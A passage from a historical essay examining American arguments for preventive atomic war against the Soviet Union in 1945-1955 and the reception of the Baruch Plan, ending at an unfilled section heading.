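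If the two countries were going to live in peace, the United States would lose little by letting its atomic monopoly lapse. Advocates of attacking therefore also had to claim that war was likely whatever America did. If that was true, the American government could choose only when to fight. The Office of Net Assessment study describes the choice as "a war that one wins now, or a war that one loses later", and links it to an old Latin maxim for statesmen, *praevenire quam praeveniri*, to prevent rather than be prevented.

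Finally, advocates of an attack compared a one-sided war soon with a much worse one later, as Russell had. This argument did not require the Soviet leaders to be planning an attack. They might stumble into a war, or a successor who inherited their bombs might want one.

This reasoning could make almost any rising state a target. A cautious leader can always imagine a rival attacking in the next decade, and the same study raises the question of whether rearmament, or even rapid population growth, might then count as an attack already under way. To single out the Soviet Union in 1946, the advocates needed evidence that war with it was likely, and most of them drew that evidence from the comparison with Hitler.

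### Why a promise would not have been enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell has explained that such a bargain can fail when power is shifting, because a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. This is called a commitment problem, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works.

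Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year for two years. In the first year, the stronger state has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. Victory would give it the full 200, but it would lose 20 in the fighting whether it won or not, so going to war is worth 0.9 × 200 − 20, or 160. In the second year, its chance of winning falls to 50 per cent and only 100 is left to win, so going to war would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 20, or 30.

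The weaker state can try to prevent an attack by handing over all 100 in the first year. But in the second year it has no reason to offer more than about 30, because the other state could not get more by fighting. The stronger state would therefore get 130 in all, and it does better by attacking at once. Both would have preferred a peace in which the stronger state took 170 and the weaker one kept 30, since a war would leave the weaker state with an expected 20, minus its own losses. But although the weaker state would agree to this in the first year, it would have no reason to keep the agreement in the second.

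In 1946 the Soviet government could have sincerely promised never to use atomic bombs to press its demands, but the United States would have had no way to hold it to that promise in 1956. This problem would have existed even if both governments had understood each other's intentions correctly.

Unlike in the usual case for preventive war, no later war happens in the example if the stronger state waits. That state attacks because it expects a bad peace, in which the other side can demand more each year. Russell had something like this in mind when he listed submission as one of the alternatives to war. An advocate who relied only on the horrors of a later atomic war still had to show that the war would happen, because a government that fears such a war may give in to avoid it.

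The commitment problem is also an argument for international control. If an international authority owned the uranium mines and ran the dangerous plants, the Soviet Union would give up part of its future strength instead of promising not to use it. The case for an attack was strongest for people who expected the Soviet Union to refuse such a scheme, or to sign it and then seize the plants.

### What the odds would have to be

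Another invented example shows how likely a later war has to be before attacking makes sense. A secure outcome, with no further danger of atomic war, is worth 100 and defeat is worth zero, before subtracting the harm done by the fighting. A war now has an 80 per cent chance of success and does 40 units of harm, while a later war has a 50 per cent chance and does 90. Let *q* be the chance of the later war if the United States waits, and *a* the chance that the Soviet Union accepts a demand backed by a threat that the United States will carry out.

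| Course | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 0.8 × 100 − 40 | 40 |
| Fight later | 0.5 × 100 − 90 | −40 |
| Wait | 100 × (1 − *q*) − 40 × *q* | 100 − 140*q* |
| Threaten, and fight if refused | 100 × *a* + 40 × (1 − *a*) | 40 + 60*a* |

Attacking is better than waiting only if 40 is more than 100 − 140*q*, which means that *q* must be above about 43 per cent. If the chance of a later war is 30 per cent, waiting is worth 58 and attacking is worth 40. A 30 per cent chance of a much worse war is frightening, but attacking gives up a 70 per cent chance of having no war at all. People who argued for fighting now only because a later war would be worse left out the chance that there would be no later war.

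The result depends heavily on how much harm each war does. If the harm from the later war is 190 instead of 90, attacking is better whenever *q* is above 25 per cent. Russell's belief that a later war might end civilisation lowered the threshold in this way. If the harm from a war now is 60 instead of 40, perhaps because the Soviet army takes Western Europe, *q* has to be above 57 per cent. Anyone who defended the attack on humanitarian grounds also had to count the Soviet dead as part of that harm.

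If the chance of a later war is 30 per cent, a threat is better than waiting when the chance of acceptance is above 30 per cent. In these figures, the threat is also never worse than an immediate attack, because a refusal leads to the same war. An advocate of surprise attack had to believe that a warning would make the war harder to win, or that a Soviet signature was worth much less than real security. If a war after a warning is worth 20 instead of 40, the threat is better than an immediate attack only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, and better than waiting only when it is above 47.5 per cent. Disagreement on these two points accounts for much of the difference between Russell and people who wanted to bomb without making a demand first.

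The table leaves out the option of waiting a year and then deciding again. While the monopoly lasted, a delay might do little harm, and it gave the United States time to learn more about Soviet intentions. But nobody knew when the last safe year would be.

### Groves and the definition of aggression

Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave one of the earliest official versions of the argument in an early 1946 memorandum about the effect of atomic weapons on the army. He wrote that if Americans were truly realistic, they would not let any foreign power make or possess atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally they trusted completely. If any other country started to make them, he wrote, a realistic United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat.

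Groves was describing a standing rule for any untrusted power and did not call for war with the Soviet Union that year. He thought Americans were too idealistic to adopt such a rule. It would not have seemed urgent to him, since he expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to build a bomb. His memorandum is good evidence that a senior officer found the idea reasonable, but weaker evidence that he was trying to start a war.

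Officers who wanted the country to accept a first strike had to contend with the American belief that the United States did not start wars. The army historian Gian Gentile thinks this belief made many of them cryptic. His *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) shows that several tried to change what counted as starting a war. In 1947 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the wartime bombing, published a report on the air war against Japan. Its main author, General Orvil Anderson, argued in it that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". By this definition, destroying that force before the enemy could use it would be defence.

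A more senior group made a similar proposal that December. It was the board the Joint Chiefs of Staff had appointed to evaluate Operation Crossroads, the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, and was headed by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The board concluded that atomic bombs, used with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". It asked the United States to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". It thought offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the country had to be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage.

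The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change. They sent the report to the White House with brackets around the relevant paragraphs and a letter acknowledging that the decision was political. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained in his own letter that the bracketed passages concerned a law that would redefine aggression and "incipient attack" and give the president a duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack. Gentile thinks Forrestal used the word "retaliation" to avoid fully endorsing preventive war, since a country cannot literally retaliate for an attack that has not happened.

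Whether the board was proposing preventive war depends on what it meant by "incipient attack". If the term meant bombers preparing to take off, the president would have had a duty to order a pre-emptive attack, but if it meant a plant making plutonium, which Anderson's definition clearly covered, his duty would have been to start a preventive war. The strategist Colin Gray, who thinks preventive war is occasionally justified, argues that pre-emption has never been controversial and that the dispute has always been about prevention. A wider definition of aggression would have let some preventive attacks count as pre-emption, so nobody would have had to defend preventive war by name.

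### Planning a war and wanting one

American officers spent much of this period planning an atomic war with the Soviet Union, which can make preventive war look more popular than it was. The first plan, Pincher, went through four drafts between April and June 1946. The Joint Chiefs approved Broiler in November 1947 and produced Crankshaft in 1948. In each plan, American bombers would open the war with a fast air offensive against Soviet industry.

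These plans set out how to win a war that had already begun. According to the early studies, the Soviet Union would avoid a major war for several years, and any earlier war would result from Soviet miscalculation. Gentile argues persuasively that the planners were thinking more about victory than deterrence, and a doctrine that gives an advantage to the side that strikes the first heavy blow does make preventive war more tempting. But officers could plan to bomb refineries on the first day of a war without recommending that the United States start it.

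Some other documents are harder to classify. In February 1947 the Joint Chiefs wrote that it would be very important to recognise early that a war was practically at hand, because entering it early would bring military advantages. This sounds like pre-emption, although "practically at hand" could cover a long time. In January General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans and a member of the Crossroads board, warned in a speech at the National War College that the Soviet Union was only a few years from having a bomb and might then launch a surprise attack. Gentile groups him with people whose reasoning suited preventive war, but a warning about a Soviet attack could equally support better radar or a larger air force.

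In April 1948 Admiral Ralph Ofstie, an adviser to the Crossroads board, sent the Navy General Board a classified memorandum that strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with atomic weapons. He also hinted that he would accept a surprise bacteriological attack if there was evidence that the Soviet Union intended to use biological weapons against America. This second proposal was closer to pre-emption, since it depended on Soviet intentions, but Ofstie seems to have felt no need to distinguish it from preventive war.

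Some officers also discussed striking first openly in the air force's professional journal. In 1947 Dale Smith proposed sending bombers on one-way missions over the Soviet Union, and concluded that "the best defense is the first offense in force." The following year Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote in an editorial that the public needed to be "enlightened" about the atomic age so that the country's leaders would have the power to act first against an enemy preparing to attack. Both men wrote mainly for other officers, and neither caused the kind of trouble that two public statements did in 1950.

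### Matthews and Anderson

By the summer of 1950 the American monopoly on atomic bombs was over, but the United States still had a large lead. It had nearly three hundred atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could carry them to Soviet targets. Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions. The Korean War had begun in June, and many Americans thought it might be the start of a larger war.

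On 25 August Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should declare its aim to be a world at peace and be willing to do whatever was needed to achieve it, including "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". TIME shortened this to "instituting ... a war of aggression for peace", which makes it sound more like a call for a surprise attack. In Gentile's longer quotation, Matthews wanted to force another country to cooperate, which is closer to Russell's policy than to bombing without warning. He did not say what cooperation would involve or how long the other country would have to decide.

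The administration had publicly disowned the speech by the next day, but Matthews kept his post until the following summer, when he left to become ambassador to Ireland.

Anderson had been commandant of the Air War College in Alabama since 1947 and often lectured there on air strategy. He taught that most of the bombers in an enemy attack would reach their targets, so the only real defence was to destroy the enemy's air power at its source. In an interview published at the end of that summer, he applied this to the Soviet Union, saying that if ordered to, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Chief of Staff of the Air Force, relieved him of his post at the beginning of September.

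Gentile attributes the decision to remove Anderson from his command to the publicity, because Anderson had openly challenged containment and frightened the public. Anderson had taught officers much the same reasoning for three years without being removed. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to him on 2 September that the affair had presented his view to the country more forcefully than would otherwise have been possible.

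Anderson's superiors tolerated the argument for preventive war in lectures and professional articles, but Vandenberg did not tolerate a serving general recommending it to the public. This evidence does not show how many of those superiors agreed with Anderson, so it does not establish that the government punished him for saying what it privately believed.

### Project Control

The Air War College continued to study the subject after Anderson left. In 1953 and 1954 a group there under Colonel Raymond Sleeper worked on a study called Project Control. The group borrowed the idea of "air control" from the Royal Air Force, which had policed Iraq and other territories mainly from the air between the world wars. British officers would make a demand of a rebellious tribe and, if it refused, bomb its villages until it gave in. This was much cheaper than occupying the country with an army.

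Sleeper's group asked whether American air power could control the Soviet Union in a similar way. The United States would use its superiority to press Soviet leaders to change their policies. If they resisted, it would increase the pressure, up to atomic attack. The proposal combined a conditional threat with the wasting-asset argument, because the threat would work only while American air power was clearly superior. It also went further than Russell's proposal, since it would have given the United States continuing influence over Soviet actions.

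The main weakness of the comparison with Iraq was that a tribe that refused a British demand could not bomb London, whereas by August 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and had tested a device that used fusion. Project Control never became national policy, but it was an official study, and officers were still working on the idea four years after the first Soviet atomic test, at the college where Anderson had taught it.

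### "Why not today?"

The best-known remark from this debate is attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design the atomic bomb, did early calculations for the hydrogen bomb and became the air force's principal adviser on nuclear weapons. It appears in *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary by the journalist Clay Blair that *Life* magazine published on 25 February 1957, seventeen days after von Neumann died. According to Blair (1957), von Neumann was one of the few scientists who advocated preventive war, and in 1950 he was saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" If the other person said five o'clock, Blair wrote, von Neumann asked why not one o'clock.

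Blair did not name anyone who had heard this or describe the occasion. Steve Heims repeated the remark in his 1980 book on von Neumann and Norbert Wiener, and William Poundstone used it again in *Prisoner's Dilemma* in 1992, which made it seem better sourced than it was. A notice of Poundstone's book, American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, dates the *Life* article to 1950. If that were right, von Neumann would have seen his words in a national magazine and could have corrected them. Ananyo Bhattacharya's 2021 biography uses the more careful "reportedly said." Nathanson's 2023 review of that biography, *Three questions about John von Neumann*, traces the quotation to the obituary.

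The quotation may not be exact. Blair gave von Neumann's age as 54, when he was 53. A book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that another famous story in the obituary also has no named source. In that story, von Neumann solves in his head a problem supposedly too hard for any existing computer. Blair also has him say of the Russians that it was a question of when, not whether, and use almost the same phrase about the hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann may have liked the phrase, or Blair may have tidied up what people told him.

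However, Blair was writing when von Neumann's friends and colleagues could still dispute the remark, and it fits other accounts of von Neumann's views. It is reasonable to treat it as a second-hand report of something he said more than once, without relying on the wording or the year.

The evidence for von Neumann's general position is better. According to Blair, he thought the world had become too small for nations to run their affairs independently. He believed world government was inevitable and should come soon, but that it could never come while Soviet Communism dominated half the globe. He therefore wanted the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons immediately and use them before the Soviet Union had any. Russell agreed with most of this but would have offered Moscow terms first.

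Von Neumann's past probably made him less patient. He was fifteen when Communists took power in Hungary, and his rich family fled. He later watched the Nazis ruin the German universities where he had done some of his best work. His daughter Marina, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought he feared totalitarianism equally from the right and the left and believed political freedom was fragile. She was explaining his hard line in general, and her account does not establish what he said about bombing in 1950.

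The date is also a problem because the Soviet Union had tested a bomb by 1950, so the original reason for haste, to strike before it had any, was gone. The passage from Bhattacharya that Nathanson quotes has von Neumann predicting war by 1946 and proposing a surprise attack to wipe out the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which did not yet exist. Von Neumann may well have modified his view after the American monopoly ended, when the aim would have been to destroy a small arsenal before it grew. Nathanson calls the proposal a pre-emptive strike, but von Neumann was not responding to signs that a Soviet attack was imminent.

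Nathanson writes that von Neumann abandoned the idea of preventive war once it was obvious that the Soviet Union had enough weapons to retaliate. This is consistent with the wasting-asset argument, which supports attacking only before that point. By June 1955, when *Fortune* published his essay "Can We Survive Technology?", von Neumann saw no complete recipe for avoiding disaster. He hoped for new political arrangements and asked for "patience, flexibility, intelligence". Bhattacharya discusses the essay in *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove*, an extract from the biography published by Literary Hub.

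### How far the thinking reached

Brodie, who knew many of the people involved, wrote in 1959 that preventive war had been a live issue, at least before 1950, among "a very small but earnest minority of American citizens". The Office of Net Assessment study goes further, concluding that the idea never got a serious hearing. *Preempt or Prevent*, a radio commentary by Gilbert based on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, claims instead that high-level civilian and military strategists seriously considered an attack in the late 1940s.

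The disagreement is partly about what counts as serious consideration. The Joint Chiefs sent the Crossroads board's proposal to the White House without trying to discredit it, so the subject certainly reached the top of the government. But they noted only that the president must decide, which fell far short of recommending a war. Most of the people known to have wanted one were air force officers, a few admirals and scientists, and writers outside the government. Another was the mathematician John Williams, an influential figure at RAND, the air force's research organisation. These people had considerable standing but did not control policy.

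The historian Marc Trachtenberg makes the best case that Brodie's description is too narrow. His article "A 'Wasting Asset'", published in the winter of 1988–89, examines how American officials reacted to the changing nuclear balance between 1949 and 1954. He found that officials worried about losing the American lead even when they weren't calling for an attack, for example when they argued about how fast to rearm and how much risk to take in a confrontation. An official could reject a surprise attack on the Soviet Union and still want to settle a dispute while America was ahead. Introducing a set of reviews of his later work, H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, describes him as arguing that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars believe.

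Few people openly recommended attacking the Soviet Union, but many more believed that the American position was worsening with time. Trachtenberg's evidence is strongest on this wider belief, and one should be careful about counting everyone who held it as a supporter of preventive war. NSC 68, for example, treated the growth of Soviet atomic strength as a reason to build up Western forces quickly.

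For several years after the American monopoly ended, people could still argue that the next war would be even worse. Brodie treated preventive war as a live issue mainly in the years before the Soviet Union had a substantial stockpile, but Matthews and Anderson spoke a year after the first Soviet test, and Project Control came later still. Buhite and Hamel (1990), in *War for Peace*, accordingly follow the question of an American preventive war up to 1955.

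## The Baruch Plan and why it was received as an imposed settlement

From June 1946, people who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union could point to a specific American offer, the Baruch Plan, that it had not accepted. They called the offer fair, and ten governments voted for it. Soviet officials and some Western critics saw it as an imposed settlement because the only country with atomic bombs had set the terms. American officials drafted the plan twice, and both drafts contributed to this objection.

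### An authority instead of a police force

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that oversaw the first draft. The committee delegated most of the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was the only nuclear physicist among them. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, presented their findings.

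The consultants first considered the most common proposal, a treaty that banned atomic weapons and sent inspectors to enforce it. They concluded unanimously that this would not work if countries kept their own atomic industries. Producing atomic fuel for power takes nearly the same steps as producing explosive for bombs, so a country could go most of the way to a bomb without breaking the treaty, and inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for. The consultants cited an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs, would take 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also have to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, which Americans would resent as much as anyone. The job would be too dreary to attract good scientists, and a poorly informed inspector could not look for a factory that worked on a principle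 he had never heard of.

Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, the separation plants and the large reactors that made explosive material. It would also do its own research on atomic explosives so that nobody got ahead of it. Countries could still run small research reactors, make radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually produce power. They would need licences from the Authority and would lease "denatured" fuel from it, which had been mixed with other material to make it unsuitable for bombs.

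This would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any national uranium mine would be a violation because, in the consultants' words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If the Authority suspected a violation at a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not expect guards to prevent this, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among the major countries. A seizure would then be an unmistakable warning, and the other countries would have similar plants with which to respond.

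The scheme depended on optimistic technical judgements. The consultants thought a secret programme from mine to bomb would be too large to hide. Groves, who had run the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, was less sure. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), he told American officials in August 1946 that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside some large American factories. He was talking about single processes, but a whole programme would also need uranium, which is why control of the mines mattered so much. Baruch later warned that the public had overestimated denaturing.

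The consultants did not specify penalties. *International Control*, a history published by the American Energy Department's OSTI, attributes this to a wish to avoid terms that suggested distrust of the Soviet Union. For enforcement, they relied on a warning early enough for other countries to act, "alone or in concert", and left those countries to decide how.

### What Baruch added

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who had directed American war industry in the First World War, to present the American position. The government had already published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which limited his freedom to start again, and he came to accept most of it. His speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), keeps the report's Authority, licences and wide distribution of plants. Baruch was more flexible than the report about ownership. He asked for "managerial control or ownership"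 of dangerous activities and let the form of control over each uranium deposit depend on local conditions.

His main addition was a set of penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for one;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
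- running a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of one.

Baruch left the severity of the penalties to the negotiating countries, but wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all agreed, so each of the five could protect itself with its veto. Baruch wanted to remove this protection, but only in atomic matters. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the Commission.

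Baruch's main argument was that time would be short. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. A long debate in the Security Council could use up most of that time. He also said that earlier attempts to renounce weapons without guarantees had failed, and that no country would give up a winning weapon in return for words alone. He wanted "an international law with teeth in it" and suggested punishing individuals too, on the principles of the Nuremberg trials.

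Removing the Security Council veto would have let a majority condemn a violator more quickly, but it would not have given the majority a way to punish the Soviet Union without fighting it. A vote would not have made unwilling governments fight, and the others could have fought without one. The change would mainly have provided legal authority, which might have mattered to hesitant countries. Speed was also a weak argument for the change, since Baruch acknowledged that presumably nobody would start a war with only one bomb.

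Acheson objected on similar grounds. In his 1969 memoir *Present at the Creation*, he recalled thinking that the language of swift and sure punishment added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly prevent Soviet acceptance. He thought the practical safeguard was a clear warning, after which other countries could act as they judged best. Since only the United States could quickly punish the Soviet Union, he expected the Soviets to see the clause as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance backing an American threat of war.

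Acheson wrote this more than twenty years later, but at least one official had doubts at the time about raising enforcement. In *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle* (1946), Doyle, a State Department assistant, advised Acheson to keep the talks to the functions of an international authority and thought it unwise even to bring up enforcement yet.

Oppenheimer's first reservations were about the proposal he had helped to write. On 5 April he discussed it at Baruch's home with members of the American delegation, including the banker John Hancock. Hancock recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer thought the proposed system was entirely incompatible with the Soviet system of the time. He wanted the United States to make an honourable proposal to find out whether the Russians would cooperate. If the offer was partly a test, adding terms that even a cooperative Soviet government might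 reject would make the test less useful. Oppenheimer later declined to become Baruch's chief scientific adviser.

Hancock's worry that countries would not act against a violator explains some of the appeal of automatic penalties. Oppenheimer seemed to him to have great faith that Americans would act quickly if another country broke the rules. Hancock recalled that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming, yet the other countries had not prepared. He thought that attacking with atomic bombs because a foreign country had broken an agreement would severely strain America's moral fibre, and he called this the crux of the issue. This is a serious reply to Acheson, whose safeguard depended on governments acting after a warning. But abolishing the veto would have allowed reluctant governments to act without making them more willing to do so.

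### The stages seen from Moscow

Baruch took most of the order in which each side would have to give things up from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, though he is often blamed for it. He pointed out in August that the idea of stages was deeply embedded in the report. The report put control of raw materials first, because a country with hidden uranium could defeat the rest of the scheme. It left the timetable for handing over American plants, stockpiles and bombs to negotiation.

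Acheson's committee said in its covering letter that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. Baruch was more definite, saying that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

The table combines his speech with the earlier proposal. Neither fixed an exact timetable, so the order of some steps is approximate.

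| Stage | Main Soviet concession | Main American concession | What the United States would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | None specified | The theory needed to understand the proposal | Its bombs, plants and manufacturing knowledge |
| The Authority begins work | Entry for surveyors, and control of Soviet uranium and thorium | The same access to American deposits, and most remaining scientific knowledge | Its bombs, plants and manufacturing knowledge |
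| The Authority takes over production | Authority plants on Soviet soil | The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, with the knowledge to run them | Its bombs and knowledge of how to build them |
| Control is fully working | Continued inspection and no national bomb programme | Disposal of bombs under the treaty, and knowledge of their construction | Experienced staff, and Authority plants on American soil |

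If the arrangement had collapsed soon after the Authority began work, the Soviet Union would already have revealed how much uranium it had and let foreign surveyors travel across a country that relied partly on size and secrecy for its defence. If it had kept to the agreement, it would also have lost the ore it needed for its own bomb. The United States would have given away some scientific knowledge, and Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as a year out of five. But the United States would still have had its bombs and the plants to make more.

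The consultants presented this as an advantage. One of their criteria for an acceptable plan was that, if it failed, "any nation such as the United States" would still be secure compared with any other. They ended by assuring readers that a collapse during the transition would leave America in a favourable position. The Government Printing Office sold the document to the public for twenty cents, so Soviet officials could read for themselves who would be better off if the plan failed.

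This does not prove that the Americans were insincere. If they had destroyed their bombs first, they would have had to trust that nobody else was secretly building any. Any order of steps would have left someone exposed for a time, and this one left the Soviet Union more exposed. The consultants partly recognised the problem. They wrote that other countries' only security at the time was America's peaceful intentions or secret atomic programmes of their own, and that countries which feared the United States would feel safer only once the Authority had plants on their soil.

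Moscow also had no firm date for the disposal of the American bombs. When Baruch's delegation met American military representatives on 22 August, Admiral Turner said the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy them, although the public seemed to think it had. General Ridgway understood that the United States would dispose of them only after every country had proved its good faith at every stage. Groves thought the stages would take at least five years, even if they overlapped.

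Hancock pointed out that the United States could not decide the date alone. He expected the treaty to set conditions and probably leave the decision to the Authority. Nobody had settled the Authority's voting rules, but in the UNAEC the Soviet Union could usually count on only one other member out of twelve. The Soviet Union therefore had reason to expect that a similar Western majority would decide when it had complied sufficiently.

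General Kenney wanted the Military Staff Committee, the officers who advised the Security Council, to check whether countries had met the conditions. According to the State Department notes, one merit of this idea was that it would in a sense keep the veto, because the committee reported to the Council. The United States might then have been able to block the surrender of its own bombs under a plan that gave the Soviet Union no veto over its punishment. Although these were different decisions, Baruch's delegation would have found the contrast hard to defend in public.

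Baruch had told the Commission that the United States stood ready "to proscribe and destroy this instrument" if the world joined in a pact. Two months later, the officials had not agreed that the bombs should eventually be destroyed. Kenney wanted the United States to hold some in trust for a United Nations force. General Lemnitzer feared that if no international body had bombs, a country would gain more by secretly making them. Ferdinand Eberstadt, one of Baruch's advisers, thought other countries would reject an American stockpile held in trust. He suggested that the United States might hold the bombs at first and later hand them to a United Nations force, before they were finally destroyed.

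### Gromyko's counter-proposal

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, presented a different plan on 19 June. It began with a three-page treaty, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). The treaty would have banned atomic weapons and set a three-month deadline for destroying existing stocks, which only the United States had. It would also have required countries to pass laws within six months to punish violations severely, according to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

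*Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (Gromyko, 1946), a separate Soviet paper, dealt with how the UNAEC should study control. The Soviet Union thus wanted to ban the weapons first and work out the controls later, the reverse of the American order. It would also have kept its veto in the Security Council.

The Soviet draft treaty that Gromyko offered did not provide for inspectors, and the Americans objected that nobody could check whether a country was keeping its promise. A government could sign the treaty, pass the required law and secretly build bombs. The consultants had already rejected even a ban policed by inspectors.

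He replied to some of this criticism in July. In *Soviet's Proposal*, a report dated 26 July, he called his convention practical and said other countries' plans might look radical but could not achieve their purpose. A few days later, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting that his critics were wrong to think he wanted only national action against violators. He said the Security Council could take international action and impose sanctions if necessary. This answered the narrow complaint that each country would have to punish itself, but a permanent member could still veto sanctions against itself.

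Gromyko also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, because only cooperation among nations could guarantee peace. The consultants agreed that inspection was not enough, but concluded that the world also needed an authority to run the dangerous plants. Gromyko did not explain in this argument how countries would know whether the others were cooperating.

Gromyko's plan posed less immediate danger to the United States than the phrase "destroy first" suggests. It banned only weapons, so the United States could have kept plants for peaceful uses and the people who knew how to make bombs. If the Americans had discovered Soviet cheating in 1947, they could probably have started making bombs again long before the Soviet Union had one. The risk would have grown over the following years, as secret Soviet work got closer to success with no reliable way for the Americans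 to detect it.

The Americans also had doubts about letting in inspectors. Doyle's memorandum reported that one State Department office thought the United States might not want to accept "unhampered inspection of military establishments and means of production". Admiral Turner was willing to open all American industrial plants if other countries did the same, and expected trade secrets to be the main difficulty. American insistence on verification was reasonable, but the government had not fully decided how much inspection it would accept at home.

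### From the first offer to the December vote

Baruch quickly won support from other delegations. On 22 June Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, told Washington that the Soviet press had reported their governments' approval and quoted most of Gromyko's speech. Truman had endorsed the whole plan two days earlier. When a reporter asked him about the veto provisions, he replied that his endorsement included "all the provisions which are in it" (Truman Library, 1946). In London, The Spectator (1946) called for an end to great speeches and for a close factual study of atomic power as a basis for practical plans for control.

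Baruch had described his proposal as a basis for discussion, but by August his delegation was treating its main terms as fixed. After Gromyko accused the Americans of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, Hancock told the military representatives that he had carefully avoided the word "compromise" in his reply. He said the United States had no intention of giving way on its basic principles, although it could accommodate other delegations on details that nobody had yet worked out.

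Governments often enter negotiations with terms they will not give up, and such terms did not by themselves make the plan an imposed settlement, but the American monopoly gave these terms unusual weight. If the talks failed, the Soviet Union would still face American bombs without any of its own. An American paper in the State Department files urged action under American leadership before other countries had atomic weapons, since America's lead would shrink with time. Officials could thus treat the monopoly as an advantage that was losing value in diplomacy as well as in war.

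The delegation also discussed how a Soviet refusal would look. Eberstadt opposed preparing a second plan because many people would conclude that the United States had deliberately offered something unacceptable and really wanted an atomic alliance against Russia. Groves wanted to show the world that the Russians had had every chance to understand and accept the plan. If they then rejected it, he thought, the United States could count on support from the world, and especially from American scientists, for "any course of action we might then find necessary". He did not specify the action and could have meant a larger bomb programme rather than an attack, but he clearly valued the offer partly because its rejection would justify further action.

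Zaidi and Dafoe think that by mid-1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had of international control. Soviet documents collected in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks carefully, although they did not necessarily think agreement was possible or desirable.

In December Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year, when three of the UNAEC's twelve members were due to leave. In a telegram of 19 December (Wilson Center 1946, in translation), Gromyko relayed provisions for a strong international control system set up by treaty. All members of the United Nations would be entitled to take part on equal terms. This would give the Soviet Union equal legal rights, but it did not remove the Soviet objection to a Western majority.

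The Working Committee sent the Commission a draft, published in the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), and the members voted on 30 December. The approved document was 85 pages long, according to a news report from the time reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. On the morning of the vote, Gromyko again asked for an early convention against atomic weapons. The majority instead recommended including the ban in a single treaty covering the whole control system, and kept the principle that no veto should protect a wilful violator.

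The Commission approved the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman gave this tally a few days later in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. Some popular accounts, including a copy of Wikipedia's *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*, wrongly state that the Soviets vetoed the Baruch Plan at the United Nations. The Soviet Union had no veto in the Commission. The mistake may come from June 1948, when it vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the Commission's findings.

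Truman called the vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The vote showed that the plan had support well beyond Washington, but several of the ten governments in favor depended on American help or protection. It also showed Moscow how it might fare in an authority where it could not block the majority.

### Wallace and Blackett

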